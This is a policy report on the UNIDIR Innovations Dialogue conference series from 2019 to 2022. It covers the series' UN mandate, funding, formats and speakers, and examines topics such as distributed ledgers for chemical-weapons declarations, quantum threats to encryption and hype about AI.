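# The UNIDIR Innovations Dialogue, 2019 to 2022

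## Why UNIDIR started the Innovations Dialogue

The Innovations Dialogue is a conference series on new technologies and international security. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva started it in August 2019 with a one-day meeting on digital technologies. Three more editions covered the life sciences (2020), deepfakes (2021) and artificial intelligence (2022). Deepfakes are media generated or altered with machine learning, mainly to mislead.

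A few terms recur throughout this report. Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons. Under arms control, states agree to limit which weapons they build, how many they hold or how they use them, but may still keep many. A dual-use technology has both peaceful and hostile uses, which makes it hard to control because a rule aimed at the weapon can easily restrict the civilian product too. A multi-stakeholder meeting brings governments together with companies, scientists, academics and civil society. This is a big step in disarmament, where only states negotiate the treaties.

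### The institute and its technology programme

UNIDIR, founded in 1980, is an autonomous institute within the UN. A Board of Trustees approves its programme of work, and its Director reports to the General Assembly every year. In the annual report issued in July 2019 (United Nations, 2019), the Director listed four services (promoting knowledge, generating ideas, facilitating dialogue and giving advice) and did not include negotiation.

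The institute is also small, with spending of $3.1 million in 2018. The regular UN budget contributed $271,900 that year, and nearly all of UNIDIR's other funding came from voluntary contributions. Donors had tied almost 85 per cent of those contributions to particular programmes or activities.

In June 2018 UNIDIR adopted a three-year research agenda that included a commitment to multi-stakeholder dialogue on the implications of new technologies. The agenda led to the Security and Technology Programme, which opened in January 2019 and took over earlier work on cyber stability and autonomous weapons. The programme aimed to support international norms on responsible practice, improve governments' understanding of how digital technology can destabilize relations between states, and find out how arms control methods could adapt to new technology. In December 2018, a month before the programme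 opened, the General Assembly asked UNIDIR for a seminar on science and technology, which clearly suited the programme's aims.

### From the disarmament agenda to resolution 73/32

India had been raising the subject at the UN for thirty years. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the subject first reached the agenda of the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, in 1988, with India as main sponsor. The Assembly adopted a resolution on it that year by 129 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions. In April 1990, scientists, strategic analysts, politicians and diplomats from over 20 countries met in Sendai, Japan, to discuss what new technology meant for peace and security, so the idea behind the Innovations Dialogue was not new. Interest then lapsed, and the Assembly passed no resolution on the item between 2006 and 2017. In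 2017 it asked the Secretary-General to report at its next session on current developments in science and technology.

Before that report appeared, Secretary-General António Guterres made the subject part of a wider plan. On 24 May 2018 Guterres announced a disarmament agenda, *Securing Our Common Future* (2018), covering everything from nuclear weapons to small arms. Its fourth part concerns future weapons. There the *Agenda for Disarmament* sorts the worries about new technology into four kinds:

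- Some weapons strain existing law. An autonomous weapon, for instance, leaves it unclear which human is accountable for an attack.
- Synthetic biology, genome editing and 3D printing could make prohibited weapons easier to obtain.
- Hypersonic weapons could unsettle relations between rival states, and cyberattacks allow hostile acts that fall short of the usual threshold for armed self-defence.
- Some weapons may simply be repugnant to the public conscience.

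In response, Guterres asked UNIDIR to produce impartial and accessible studies, and to convene states, researchers, civil society and the private sector to examine the implications of various technologies. He gave UNIDIR the task of holding this kind of dialogue about six months before the Assembly made its own request.

The report on science and technology (A/73/177) followed in July 2018. It covered artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, biology and chemistry, missiles and missile defence, and space-based, electromagnetic and materials technologies. It also included the views of member states.

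On 30 October India submitted a draft resolution that welcomed the report and added the request to UNIDIR. *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2018), the First Committee's record of the draft, lists nine co-sponsors: Austria, Bhutan, the Central African Republic, Croatia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven more states joined later, including Canada, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council sponsored the draft, but the committee adopted it without a vote on 8 November. The General Assembly also adopted it without a vote, as resolution 73/32, on 5 December 2018.

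In paragraph 6, the Assembly asked UNIDIR to hold a "one-day focused informal seminar" in Geneva during 2019 and to pay for it with voluntary contributions. The seminar was to cover the role of science and technology in international security and disarmament, and "to facilitate dialogue among relevant stakeholders" on current developments and their possible effects. The paragraph does not provide for a second meeting, a negotiated outcome or a report back to the Assembly.

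That modesty probably helped, because a single day of informal talks paid for by donors gave states much less to object to than the two cyber security proposals before the Assembly on the same day. The Assembly needed a recorded vote to set up a working group on cyber security, and 46 states voted against it, according to the UN press release *General Assembly Adopts 67 Disarmament Drafts*. It also postponed a United States proposal for a separate group of cyber experts because its budget committee had not yet examined the cost, about $1.3 million over three years.

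### One seminar, then a series

The General Assembly had asked only for a one-day meeting in 2019, but UNIDIR was planning an annual event before the first meeting took place. In the July 2019 report to the Assembly, the Director wrote that "at the request of the General Assembly in its resolution 73/32" UNIDIR would begin an annual seminar, a new "flagship event" called the Innovations Dialogue. On its web page for the meeting of 19 August, *Innovations Dialogue 2019*, UNIDIR also calls it the "first annual" dialogue and a response to the resolution.

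UNIDIR's conference report, *The 2019 Innovations Dialogue*, describes the request more accurately, as one for a one-day informal seminar, and presents further editions as a commitment of UNIDIR's own Security and Technology Programme. By the Director's report for 2020, published the following summer (United Nations, 2021), the series was one of UNIDIR's three annual flagship events, alongside the space security and cyber stability conferences. The Director wrote that UNIDIR had inaugurated the dialogue "following a request from the General Assembly". That is true of the first edition, but a reader could easily think the Assembly had mandated all of them.

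The Assembly could have given such a mandate in December 2019, when it returned to the item. In resolution 74/35, again titled *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2019), it welcomed the seminar it had mandated the year before but did not ask UNIDIR for another. It encouraged member states to organize their own conferences, seminars, workshops and exhibitions, for almost the same purpose it had given for UNIDIR's seminar. The 2022 draft, whose sponsors included India, repeats that paragraph. Neither that draft nor the 2024 text, which India submitted and the First Committee adopted without a vote, contains a request to UNIDIR.

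UNIDIR itself decided to hold a second edition in 2020. As an autonomous institute, it did not need the General Assembly's permission to hold a conference. Its trustees had endorsed a research agenda that called for this kind of dialogue, and the Secretary-General's plan of May 2018 did not limit the number of meetings. But this was a weaker basis for the series than a standing request from all member states would have been. Nobody outside the institute and its donors had committed to keeping the series going, and no intergovernmental body was waiting for its results.

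### The case for another forum

By 2019 the UN already had several forums for discussing technology and security. A group of governmental experts and an open-ended working group, which all member states could join, were both dealing with state behaviour in cyberspace. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, were discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention.

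UNIDIR argued in its 2019 conference report that such talks had narrow mandates, dealt mostly with current or near-term technology, and involved companies and technical experts to varying degrees. It also said that relevant breakthroughs can come from physics, materials science, biology or robotics, and that diplomats with existing treaties to look after will always put off looking for emerging technologies.

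The complaint about narrow mandates is accurate but weaker than it seems. Rival governments are often willing to meet only because the mandate is narrow, and the vote on the cyber working group shows how contentious even a single subject could be. Together, the narrow forums also covered a wide range of subjects. In the preamble to resolution 73/32, the Assembly listed discussions of science and technology at the International Atomic Energy Agency, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, among the parties to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons), in the Conference on Disarmament and in the UN's outer space committee. The Assembly also asked for "due regard to avoiding duplication".

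None of these bodies covered general-purpose technologies that had no treaty of their own. Three of the four subjects of the 2019 meeting fit that description well: quantum computing, the Internet of Things, and distributed ledgers, which are shared records that many parties hold and that are hard to alter unnoticed. The fourth, artificial intelligence, fits only in part. UNIDIR's event page describes all four as absent from formal disarmament agendas, but UNIDIR makes a narrower and more defensible claim in the conference report. There it acknowledges that the talks on autonomous weapons had begun to consider artificial intelligence, and claims a gap only for the technology's uses beyond weapon systems.

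The complaint about short horizons is weakest for biology, because the parties to the biological weapons treaty had scheduled expert meetings on science and technology for 2018 to 2020. UNIDIR chose the life sciences for its second edition, although the Director had told the Assembly in 2019 that the series would focus on technologies not yet on formal agendas. A broader public meeting may still have been worth holding alongside the treaty's own, but the lack of an existing forum cannot have been the reason for it.

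Uneven participation is the best supported of UNIDIR's complaints. Companies develop much of the technology in question, and states cannot easily judge or govern technology they hear about late and second-hand. *3 Key Takeaways from the Innovations Dialogue*, written by an outside participant in the 2019 meeting for the Canadian peace research organization Project Ploughshares, makes a similar point. It says that dialogue on arms control between technologists, policymakers, industry and civil society "remains under-appreciated and under-developed". It also calls for including technology workers, among them those who had suffered for speaking out about their employers' projects. Project Ploughshares works for disarmament and so shares UNIDIR's starting point, which limits how much its agreement proves.

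Companies and experts already had places to meet diplomats to discuss cyber security. UNIDIR's cyber stability conference in September 2018 was a multi-stakeholder event and the largest in its series up to then, and in January 2019 more than 130 people attended the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's public hearings in Geneva. The better argument for the Innovations Dialogue was that most other technologies had no comparable forum.

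UNIDIR conceded in its 2019 conference report that praise for multi-stakeholder approaches "borders on cliché", that extra participants can sometimes hinder progress, and that bringing people together may achieve little unless somebody can translate between their professions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, told the conference that UN processes might move too slowly to keep up with technology, but she also urged a better understanding of existing disarmament instruments before anyone proposed new ones.

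### Objectives and funders

UNIDIR gave the series three objectives, under the headings of new approaches, new relationships and new tools.

New approaches meant building a shared understanding of complicated subjects through factual discussion of both benefits and risks. New relationships meant bringing together states, companies and scientists, who each had a part in the problem. UNIDIR thought that states rushing to be first with a military application can set off an arms race where no rules exist. It also thought that companies lead innovation without a settled view of their responsibility for its effects on security, and that scientists are rarely taught to consider those effects. New tools meant using innovations for disarmament itself, for example by tracking weapons stockpiles and exports with distributed ledgers.

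Two of the three objectives clearly draw on resolution 73/32, in which the Assembly invited states to apply science to the verification of disarmament and stressed the importance of engaging with industry, researchers and civil society. All three describe things that participants might learn or begin, rather than a product, such as a set of recommendations, that an outsider could later use to judge whether a meeting had succeeded.

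Germany, India, Qatar and Switzerland paid for the 2019 meeting. All but Qatar had also sponsored the resolution. From 2020 to 2022, several European governments and Microsoft financed the Security and Technology Programme, which ran the later editions. Microsoft was one of the companies whose products were under discussion. In 2020, UNIDIR adopted guiding principles for dealing with private and philanthropic partners.

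Earmarking was the larger constraint. In 2020 donors earmarked about 84 per cent of their voluntary contributions for specific programmes or activities, so an annual conference on technology could last only while some of them wanted to pay for that kind of work. That year the General Assembly urged states to give without earmarking, to protect UNIDIR's viability, independence and impartiality.

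## How the meetings were run and reported

UNIDIR designed the first Innovations Dialogue partly as a workshop, with small groups and time for discussion. By the fourth edition it had become a long day of panels that anyone could follow online.

### The 2019 meeting

The first edition ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on 19 August 2019 at the Palais des Nations, the UN's main building in Geneva. UN Web TV broadcast it. UNIDIR's final agenda (2019) starts with half an hour of remarks from the head of the UN's Geneva office and from three of the four sponsoring governments.

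The first working session opened with a fictional video by Dawn Thomas of CNA, an American research organization, about a future in which quantum computing, distributed ledgers and the Internet of Things are used throughout daily life, finance and security. In the story, the benefits come with a race for technological supremacy, shifting alliances and a changing balance between technological haves and have-nots. UNIDIR explained that policymakers' discussions of new technology often stay abstract, especially when they consider one technology at a time.

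Participants then split into three groups for an hour and three quarters, each led by a technical expert and a security policy expert. For example, Patrick Towa of IBM Research and Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the quantum computing group. The groups discussed basic questions about what the technology is, how it works, and what its spread might mean for security. Participants could attend only one group, so after lunch the three groups had 15 minutes in total to report back to everyone.

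Artificial intelligence, the fourth subject, had a 40-minute "fireside chat" instead of an introductory group. This was a moderated conversation between two researchers about the technology's effects beyond weapon systems. The afternoon panel discussed practical uses in arms control, with speakers from the Swiss defence procurement agency, Finland's nuclear safety regulator, a Singapore university and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). UNIDIR reported that participants found concrete cases valuable because they show how hard it is to put a control into practice.

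Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, gave a ten-minute keynote by video link. Renata Dwan, then UNIDIR's Director, moderated a 55-minute open discussion on how to bring technology into all disarmament talks and how to involve technical specialists better. Participants criticized holding expert discussions in silos and warned against "tech hype", the belief that any single innovation changes everything.

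The small groups and the open discussion took up 160 of the day's 350 working minutes. The next three agendas include no small groups, and each closes with a panel.

### Online in 2020, hybrid from 2021

The format first changed in 2020, when the pandemic forced UNIDIR to hold the second edition on the WebEx video platform. It ran on the afternoon of 20 August and from 9:30 a.m. to 2 p.m. on 21 August. After a keynote on genetic engineering, three panels covered the creation, production and delivery of biological weapons. Each panel had two speakers, much as experts had been paired in 2019.

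In the next session, called a debrief, Daniel Feakes of UNODA and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London explained what the technical panels meant for arms control. UNIDIR had called for this kind of translation between professions in 2019, and in effect it now set aside a session for it.

UNIDIR also spread the discussion over three months. It ran a two-hour webinar on 17 August, which UNIDIR's *Scientific and Technological Responses to Pandemics* (2020) calls a "primer event". Speakers from the World Health Organization, South Korea's disease control agency, New York University and BlueDot, a company that tracks outbreaks, discussed whether tools for detecting natural epidemics could also strengthen the biological weapons treaty. On 19 October Lentzos returned for a second webinar, with Nancy Connell of Johns Hopkins University. According to UNIDIR's announcement (2020), the second webinar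 would draw on the August discussions and on a study of advances in the life sciences that UNIDIR had published.

People could attend the third edition, on 25 August 2021, at the Fairmont Grand Hotel in Geneva or watch it online. It consisted of a keynote and five panels. *Deepfakes, Trust & International Security* (Anand and Bianco, 2021) reports 20 expert speakers of 15 nationalities and nearly 1,000 participants.

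UNIDIR moved the fourth edition, on 20 October 2022, to the Ford Foundation's building in New York and again broadcast the day online. It had six panels and no keynote. Anand and He (2023), in *AI Disruption, Peace & Security*, count 26 speakers, again of 15 nationalities, and nearly 1,700 participants. The largest panel had eight speakers and lasted 100 minutes, which left about twelve minutes for each speaker, including the moderator's questions.

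Neither the conference report nor the event page, UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2022* (2022), explains the choice of New York. The most likely reason is that the General Assembly's First Committee meets there every October, so many disarmament diplomats were already in the city. The venue is also a short walk from UN headquarters. The move meant late hours for the online audience in Geneva, where the programme ran from 2:30 p.m. until midnight.

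The second attendance figure is 70 per cent higher than the first, from a year earlier, but the two are hard to compare. Both combine people in the room with people online, and UNIDIR does not say whether somebody who registered and watched for five minutes counts as a participant. The subject and the city also changed between the two years. The conference reports for 2019 and 2020 give no attendance figures. UNIDIR (2021) told the General Assembly that the institute's trustees had noted some 7,600 participants in its activities during 2020, but that total covers every event of the year.

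### Who was on the programme

The agendas are better evidence of who took part. The table below counts everyone with a speaking role in a keynote, panel, fireside chat or small group, but not moderators or people who gave only opening or closing remarks. It categorizes speakers with two affiliations by the one listed first in the agenda. Counted this way, the totals for 2021 and 2022 match UNIDIR's own.

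| Edition | Government | International body | Company | Research or civil society | Total | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 13% |
| 2020 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 17 | 18% |
| 2021 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 20 | 35% |
| 2022 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 26 | 19% |
| All four | 11 | 15 | 17 | 35 | 78 | 22% |

Some of these choices are debatable. The company column includes an industry association in 2019, a consultancy in 2020 and the BBC, a public broadcaster, in 2021. Two of the 2022 researchers also had company posts, at Boston Consulting Group and at Lyft and Google X, and counting them under companies would raise that year's company share to 27 per cent. The 2020 agenda lists the speaker Cheng Tang under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, but UNIDIR's *The 2020 Innovations Dialogue* (2020) describes Tang as the board's former chair and a current adviser to the Chinese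 authority that implements the chemical weapons treaty.

About a fifth of the speakers came from companies, although the organizers repeatedly stressed that companies lead innovation. Company speakers outnumbered researchers only in 2021, by one. This was probably because the subject that year was deepfakes, and social media platforms and start-ups had the most direct experience of them.

The meetings sometimes lacked speakers from the organisations whose work they discussed. In 2022 the company speakers came from Microsoft, Sony, the security firm Kaspersky and two smaller businesses, Remesh and Kosa.ai. No speaker represented OpenAI or DeepMind, already two of the leading AI laboratories. The 2020 edition dealt at length with amateur biologists, but the speaker on that community, Todd Kuiken, was a university researcher, and no speaker represented a community laboratory.

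Microsoft is the only company that had speakers at more than one edition. In 2021, Ashish Jaiman spoke on the panel about how people make and spread deepfakes, and Kaja Ciglic joined Nakamitsu on the closing panel about digital trust. Daniel Kluttz spoke in 2022. Microsoft also helped fund the Security and Technology Programme in both years, and UNIDIR's *Peace and security in the age of neurotechnologies* lists Microsoft among the co-sponsors of the 2025 edition.

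Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments regulate its products, was both a donor and a source of expertise. UNIDIR discloses the funding at the front of each report, but the agendas inside do not mention it beside the speakers' names. There is no evidence that Microsoft bought its speaking places. It had relevant knowledge to offer, and it had no speakers in 2020, although it was already a funder.

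The meetings had fewer speakers from governments than from companies. In 2019 diplomats gave opening and closing remarks but sat on none of the panels. Ambassadors from Kenya and the Philippines joined the last panel in 2020, a Mexican foreign ministry official spoke in 2021, and a Brazilian diplomat who worked with technology companies spoke in 2022. Many more diplomats may have been in the audience, and the programmes usually had experts explain a technology to them.

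### What the conference reports can show

UNIDIR published a summary of each edition. It credits the *2019 Innovations Dialogue Report* (2019) to its Security and Technology Programme and names no individual author. Three of the report's contributors had moderated sessions. Alisha Anand, who worked for the programme, wrote the 2020 report alone, the 2021 report with her colleague Belén Bianco, and the 2022 report with another colleague, Wenting He.

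The structure of the reports also changed. The 2019 report covers the day session by session, then groups its lessons under the three objectives of the series. The 2020 and 2021 reports open with reflections for the arms control or security community, then present the more technical material. The 2022 report follows the order of the meeting, from the state of AI to its effects on peace and security and then to responsible AI, which means turning principles into practical checks at every stage of a system's life.

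The reports on the last three meetings each came out at least three months after the event. Anand and He's reference list dates the 2020 report to 1 December 2020, a little over three months after the meeting, and the 2021 report to 22 December 2021, almost four months after. Their own report, on the 2022 meeting, has a 2023 copyright, and they last checked its web sources on 1 February 2023. Recordings were available in the meantime. The delay mattered most for the 2022 edition, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the speakers had described the state of the field but before UNIDIR published its summary of what they said.

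UNIDIR's summaries of its own meetings are good evidence of who spoke, in what order, on which questions, and which points UNIDIR thought worth passing on. They are weaker evidence of what the participants believed. The 2019 report describes "broad agreement", but there is no vote or survey to check this against, and the report attributes few views to named speakers. A speaker's objection could easily have been left out of the summary. The Project Ploughshares account helps a little, but it gives only one participant's view of one edition.

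The reports also mix what speakers said with material from later background reading. Many of the web sources in *Life Sciences, International Security and Disarmament* (Anand, 2020) have access dates in September and October, after the August meeting. Anand and Bianco cite an article from 30 September 2021, five weeks after their meeting. Such reading makes a report more useful as an introduction to the subject but less reliable as a record of the meeting. The 2022 report is easier to check because Anand and He attribute many points to a named speaker and panel and link to the recording.

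Anand and He attribute their claims carefully, but their two paragraphs on Microsoft's internal system for reviewing its AI products draw on Microsoft's website, a Microsoft blog post and Kluttz's talk, none of which is independent of the company. Their account is good evidence of how Microsoft described the system. An outsider would have to investigate whether the system ever stopped a product.

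UNIDIR's own evaluations warrant the most caution. It wrote that the 2019 meeting "demonstrated the value of convening different communities", but gave no measure of what anyone had learned or done as a result. The three later reports are not binding on states, and each has a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the UN, UNIDIR or the sponsors.

The traceable uses of the conference findings are mostly UNIDIR's own. Anand cites the 2019 report in the 2020 one, Anand and He cite the 2020 and 2021 reports, and the October 2020 webinar reused that year's discussions. All of the later reports also cite the Secretary-General's 2018 report on science and technology as recognizing UNIDIR's role as a source of ideas and a convener, and the last two cite his 2021 report for the same point. The 2018 report appeared before the series existed. This recognition is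 some evidence of UNIDIR's standing, but it does not show that governments or other researchers used the conference findings.

### A requirement without a method

Every edition was based on the belief that governments cannot handle new technology alone. In its 2019 report UNIDIR concludes that for digital innovation the multi-stakeholder approach "is not an option but a requirement". Anand uses almost the same words about the life sciences a year later. Anand and He argue that states cannot grasp the issues around AI without companies, start-ups, university laboratories and individuals, because much AI research is open and these groups drive it. UNIDIR still held this view in 2025, when its co-deputy head Gosia Loy called the technology community's involvement in setting rules for AI "absolutely indispensable" (UN News, *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’*).

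The same reports contain serious doubts about how to involve multiple stakeholders. UNIDIR conceded in 2019 that extra participants can hinder progress, and it also wrote that a multi-stakeholder approach may make no sense in some situations. It advised organizers to work out who needs to take part for a given purpose, and expected no single model to fit every case.

Anand is blunter, finding "scant evidence" on how to involve many different groups effectively in making policy. It is unclear who should take part, what would make them representative, and how to allow for differences in power. Many countries have no tradition of public engagement in making regulations. Officials often do not know which organizations are active in the field, so Anand recommends surveying them before planning how to involve them. Biosecurity specialists and innovators also lack trust in each other, and the problem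 is worst with amateur biologists, whose work many see as high-risk. Finally, states control disarmament treaties, and they will not include other groups without the political will to do so.

UNIDIR makes a convincing case that governments need knowledge held by companies and scientists, but this does not show that they need a large public conference to get it. A ministry can hire specialists, commission a study, hold a closed hearing or require companies to disclose information, and the reports do not compare the conference with any of these. A conference does have some advantages, since it is open to small states that cannot afford their own experts and lets company representatives and diplomats question each other in public.

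Giving outsiders a share in decisions is a much larger step. Anand distinguishes between involving them in writing rules and in applying those rules, which includes deciding whether a technology is desirable at all. The Innovations Dialogue tested neither, because it had no rules to write or apply. It could show that diplomats, engineers and company representatives will take part in the same one-day programme, but not that they can govern a technology together.

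In four years UNIDIR had tried small groups, an online meeting and two hybrid conferences. It could have collected some of the missing evidence by asking participants what they learned in each or whom they contacted afterwards, but the reports contain no such survey. The changes of format were therefore of limited use as an experiment, although UNIDIR had called in 2019 for experimenting with different arrangements.

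Since 2023 the format has been fairly stable, with one hybrid day in Geneva each year. The topics were AI on the battlefield in 2023, quantum technologies in 2024 and neurotechnologies in 2025, and UNIDIR scheduled a meeting on electromagnetic disruption for 11 November 2026 (UNIDIR 2026). The main changes were that the Geneva science foundation GESDA joined as a partner for the 2024 meeting (GESDA 2024) and that the 2025 meeting added a poster exhibition.

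## Digital technologies and life sciences: the 2019 and 2020 editions

Speakers at the first two editions considered how new technology might help or undermine arms control. The most concrete proposal in 2019 was to keep treaty records on shared ledgers, and the most concrete problem raised in 2020 was a gap in governments' export control lists.

### Quantum computers, ledgers and connected devices

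An ordinary computer stores information as bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses quantum bits, which can be in a combination of both states and can be linked so that the state of one depends on another. Reading out a quantum computer gives only one result, so it has a large advantage only on problems where an algorithm can make the wrong answers cancel out. UNIDIR's 2019 conference report was therefore too general in saying that quantum computing brings "exponential increases in computing capabilities". Factoring very large numbers is one problem where quantum computers do have a large advantage, and much of today's encryption is secure only because factoring is so hard for ordinary computers.

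UNIDIR expected quantum computers to allow larger simulations and improve machine learning for military planning. The main risk was that a powerful enough machine would break many current encryption methods. Only a few states and companies could afford the research, so the gap between those with quantum computers and those without might widen. To protect communications, the report suggests quantum key distribution, in which two parties exchange an encryption key using quantum particles. Anyone who intercepts the particles disturbs them, which reveals the eavesdropping. The report presents this as a use of quantum algorithms, but the method needs special communications equipment, not a quantum computer.

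The most familiar form of distributed ledger groups new entries into blocks. Each block includes a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the previous block. If someone changes an old entry, the hashes no longer match, and the other participants can check this against their own copies. Anyone can join a permissionless ledger, but an administrator decides who may join a permissioned one.

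UNIDIR thought ledgers would suit treaties, which have a limited number of members who may not trust each other. A ledger can also prove that a document exists without revealing its contents. Ledgers could track weapons and exports, and could also support nuclear safeguards, which are used to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The risks were that attackers could compromise the software or the platform, and that participants could enter false data.

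The Internet of Things consists of objects that contain sensors, chips and actuators (parts that act on their surroundings, such as motors or valves) and exchange data with little human involvement. In an ammunition store, for example, connected sensors can report temperature and humidity, so staff know when explosives are no longer safe to keep. But every connected device gives attackers another way in. For years many common devices lacked basic security and could not be updated, and attackers used networks of hijacked devices to attack online services and even critical infrastructure.

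UNIDIR doubted that traditional arms control would work for technologies that private companies develop and that people can easily copy. It suggested alternatives such as technical standards, taxes on particular technologies and incentives for companies, but did not develop any of them into a proposal.

### How a ledger could reconcile chemical declarations

One practical case at the 2019 meeting was the use of ledgers in chemical weapons control. Each year, the 193 member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention must each declare how much they traded of certain chemicals that have legitimate uses but could also serve as weapons. The declarations often conflict, and UNIDIR noted that a conflict might even indicate a treaty violation.

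Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues (2025) explain how this happens in *MATCH 2.0*, a report on a prototype ledger that the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, built with two software companies. Chemical companies report their yearly imports and exports to a national authority, which adds them up by chemical and country and sends the totals to the OPCW early the next year. In the summer, the OPCW tells states where one country's exports do not match another's imports. The national authorities must then find the cause, sometimes through embassies, and this can take from several months to more than a year.

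Discrepancies appeared in 75 per cent of the transfers that states declared for 2023, up from 66 per cent for 2017. Many have mundane causes, such as a misplaced decimal point or a company not realizing that a flame retardant contains a listed chemical. Companies in a customs union may treat a shipment to another member country as domestic. Others report the country where they signed the contract, although the OPCW wants to know where the goods physically went.

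Suppose that a company in country A ships 12.5 tonnes of a listed chemical to a company in country B, which mistakenly records 1.25 tonnes. At present, each country adds its company's figure to a national total. Months later, the OPCW can see that B's declared imports are 11.25 tonnes lower than A's declared exports, but not which shipment caused the difference.

On a shared ledger, both companies would record the same transaction, and the system would flag the mismatch as soon as the second figure went in. The importer would then add a correction. The original entry would stay visible, so an auditor could see what changed and when. At the end of the year, the software would calculate both countries' totals from the corrected records, so the totals would match.

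But the ledger does not show what was in the container. If both companies enter 1.25 tonnes for a 12.5-tonne shipment, or both omit the shipment, their records agree and the system raises no alarm. The hashes only protect an entry against later changes, so checking whether it was true to begin with requires independent evidence, such as a customs record or an inspection. UNIDIR made the same point in 2019 and recommended that ledgers supplement existing tools, not replace them.

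An ordinary database run by the OPCW could also match the two halves of a transaction. A distributed ledger's advantage over such a database is that nobody has to trust the operator not to alter the records. This advantage may matter little here, because many national authorities told the Stimson team they would find it easier to join a system offered by the OPCW.

### Artificial intelligence, hype and definitions

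The agenda for the 2019 fireside chat on AI beyond weapon systems covered cyber conflict, command and control, and data analysis for strategic decisions. The speakers were Kobi Leins of the University of Melbourne and Arun Sukumar of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank.

According to UNIDIR, the session's main recommendation was to stop discussing AI as a single technology. An AI system consists of data, sensors that collect the data, algorithms that process it and actuators that carry out the result. This breakdown is useful because the elements need different policies. Limiting the sale of sensors, for instance, would not correct biased data. But the breakdown fits a drone better than a chatbot, which has no sensors or actuators in the usual sense.

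The speakers were most concerned about data. They wanted governments to understand what data can be used for before rushing to buy AI products or writing rules on sharing and selling data. For example, a transport department might sell its traffic and vehicle registration records without asking the interior or foreign ministry whether the sale would endanger security.

They also noted that countries differ in how they design algorithms and protect privacy. According to the report, this makes useful applications harder to spread but also means there is no single point of failure. However, different national policies will not protect countries from a shared fault if they buy their systems from the same few suppliers.

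The report also warns that films and media hype often shape ideas about new technology more than evidence does. It describes innovation as a marathon rather than a winner-takes-all race. The report sometimes exaggerates too, calling the data on a ledger "tamper proof" a few paragraphs before explaining that someone could compromise it.

The outside participant who wrote about the meeting for Project Ploughshares also noticed the hype, and reported a panelist's remark that some policymakers think of AI as a magic bullet. The writer's first conclusion was that people needed to define their terms more clearly, or at least say which aspect of a technology they meant, so that experts and officials would not misunderstand each other, and that even a simple primer would help.

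The writer also concluded that participants were worried about the cyber security of both new devices and old weapon systems, including nuclear ones, with components designed decades earlier under very different security conditions. The writer wanted environmental advocates, especially young ones, to take part in such discussions. This account supports UNIDIR's on hype and the need for concrete cases, and it puts more emphasis on definitions.

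### Ledgers and encryption since 2019

Ledgers for arms control have reached the prototype and trial stage. In March 2020 the Finnish nuclear regulator, which had sent a speaker to the 2019 meeting, helped demonstrate SLAFKA in Helsinki. This permissioned ledger gives each batch of nuclear material a digital identity and records its movements. The Stimson Center's *Blockchain Prototype for Safeguarding Nuclear Material Unveiled & Demonstrated* (2020) calls it the world's first blockchain prototype for safeguarding nuclear material.

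Five years later, *Review of Blockchain-Based Approaches to Spent Fuel Management in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) still described SLAFKA as a proof of concept. The review also covers a successful trial at Sellafield, a British nuclear site, where a ledger tracked waste and helped staff check workers' qualifications quickly. The trial addressed a site operator's needs rather than verification between states. *Blockchain and Quantum Technologies for Securing the Global Nuclear Supply Chain* (Ahmed, 2026) considers another industrial problem, counterfeit parts in civil nuclear plants.

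The chemical project has gone further. The Stimson Center tested the first version from 2021 to 2023 with five fictional states and four chemicals, then expanded it to 49 chemicals. Twelve national authorities, the OPCW and three other organizations tried the second version for a total of 362 hours. Vestergaard and colleagues conclude that a ledger can flag discrepancies early enough for companies to resolve them before reporting to their governments.

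The trial is weak evidence of how the system would perform in practice. All the trade was fictional, so the team could not measure how many real discrepancies the ledger would remove. *MATCH 2.0 Enters Demonstration and Live Testing Phase*, by Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, reports that the fictional customs office approved every shipment because real procedures for refusing one vary too much to model simply. Two of the article's five authors work for the companies that developed the software and also co-wrote the 2025 report.

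Many of the remaining obstacles are legal and political. Some national authorities said they might need new legislation before they could use outside software. Others feared "verification creep", in which officials gain access to confidential business transactions that the treaty does not require companies to disclose. One critic called the exercise "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books", since the ledger is not meant to catch deliberate smuggling. Vestergaard and colleagues reply that suspicious shipments are easier to find once honest traders' records match. This is reasonable, but it makes the ledger an aid to investigators rather than a means of verification.

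The OPCW still sends discrepancy notices after the fact. In 2025 it sent them through its secure exchange system to 44 member states, according to OPCW (2026). The Stimson team has proposed a tabletop exercise with three or four national authorities as the next step.

Governments have done more about the threat to encryption. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to finish switching to this kind of encryption by 2035. The new methods rely on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard even for a quantum computer. They run on ordinary computers, so they don't need the special equipment required for quantum key distribution, the protection that UNIDIR described in 2019.

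### How new biology might affect weapons

Andrew Hessel, the president of a company that designs viruses to attack cancer cells, opened the 2020 edition by describing how cheap it had become to read DNA and how much easier it had become to write it. The three panels that followed covered gene editing, new kinds of laboratory, and nanobiotechnology.

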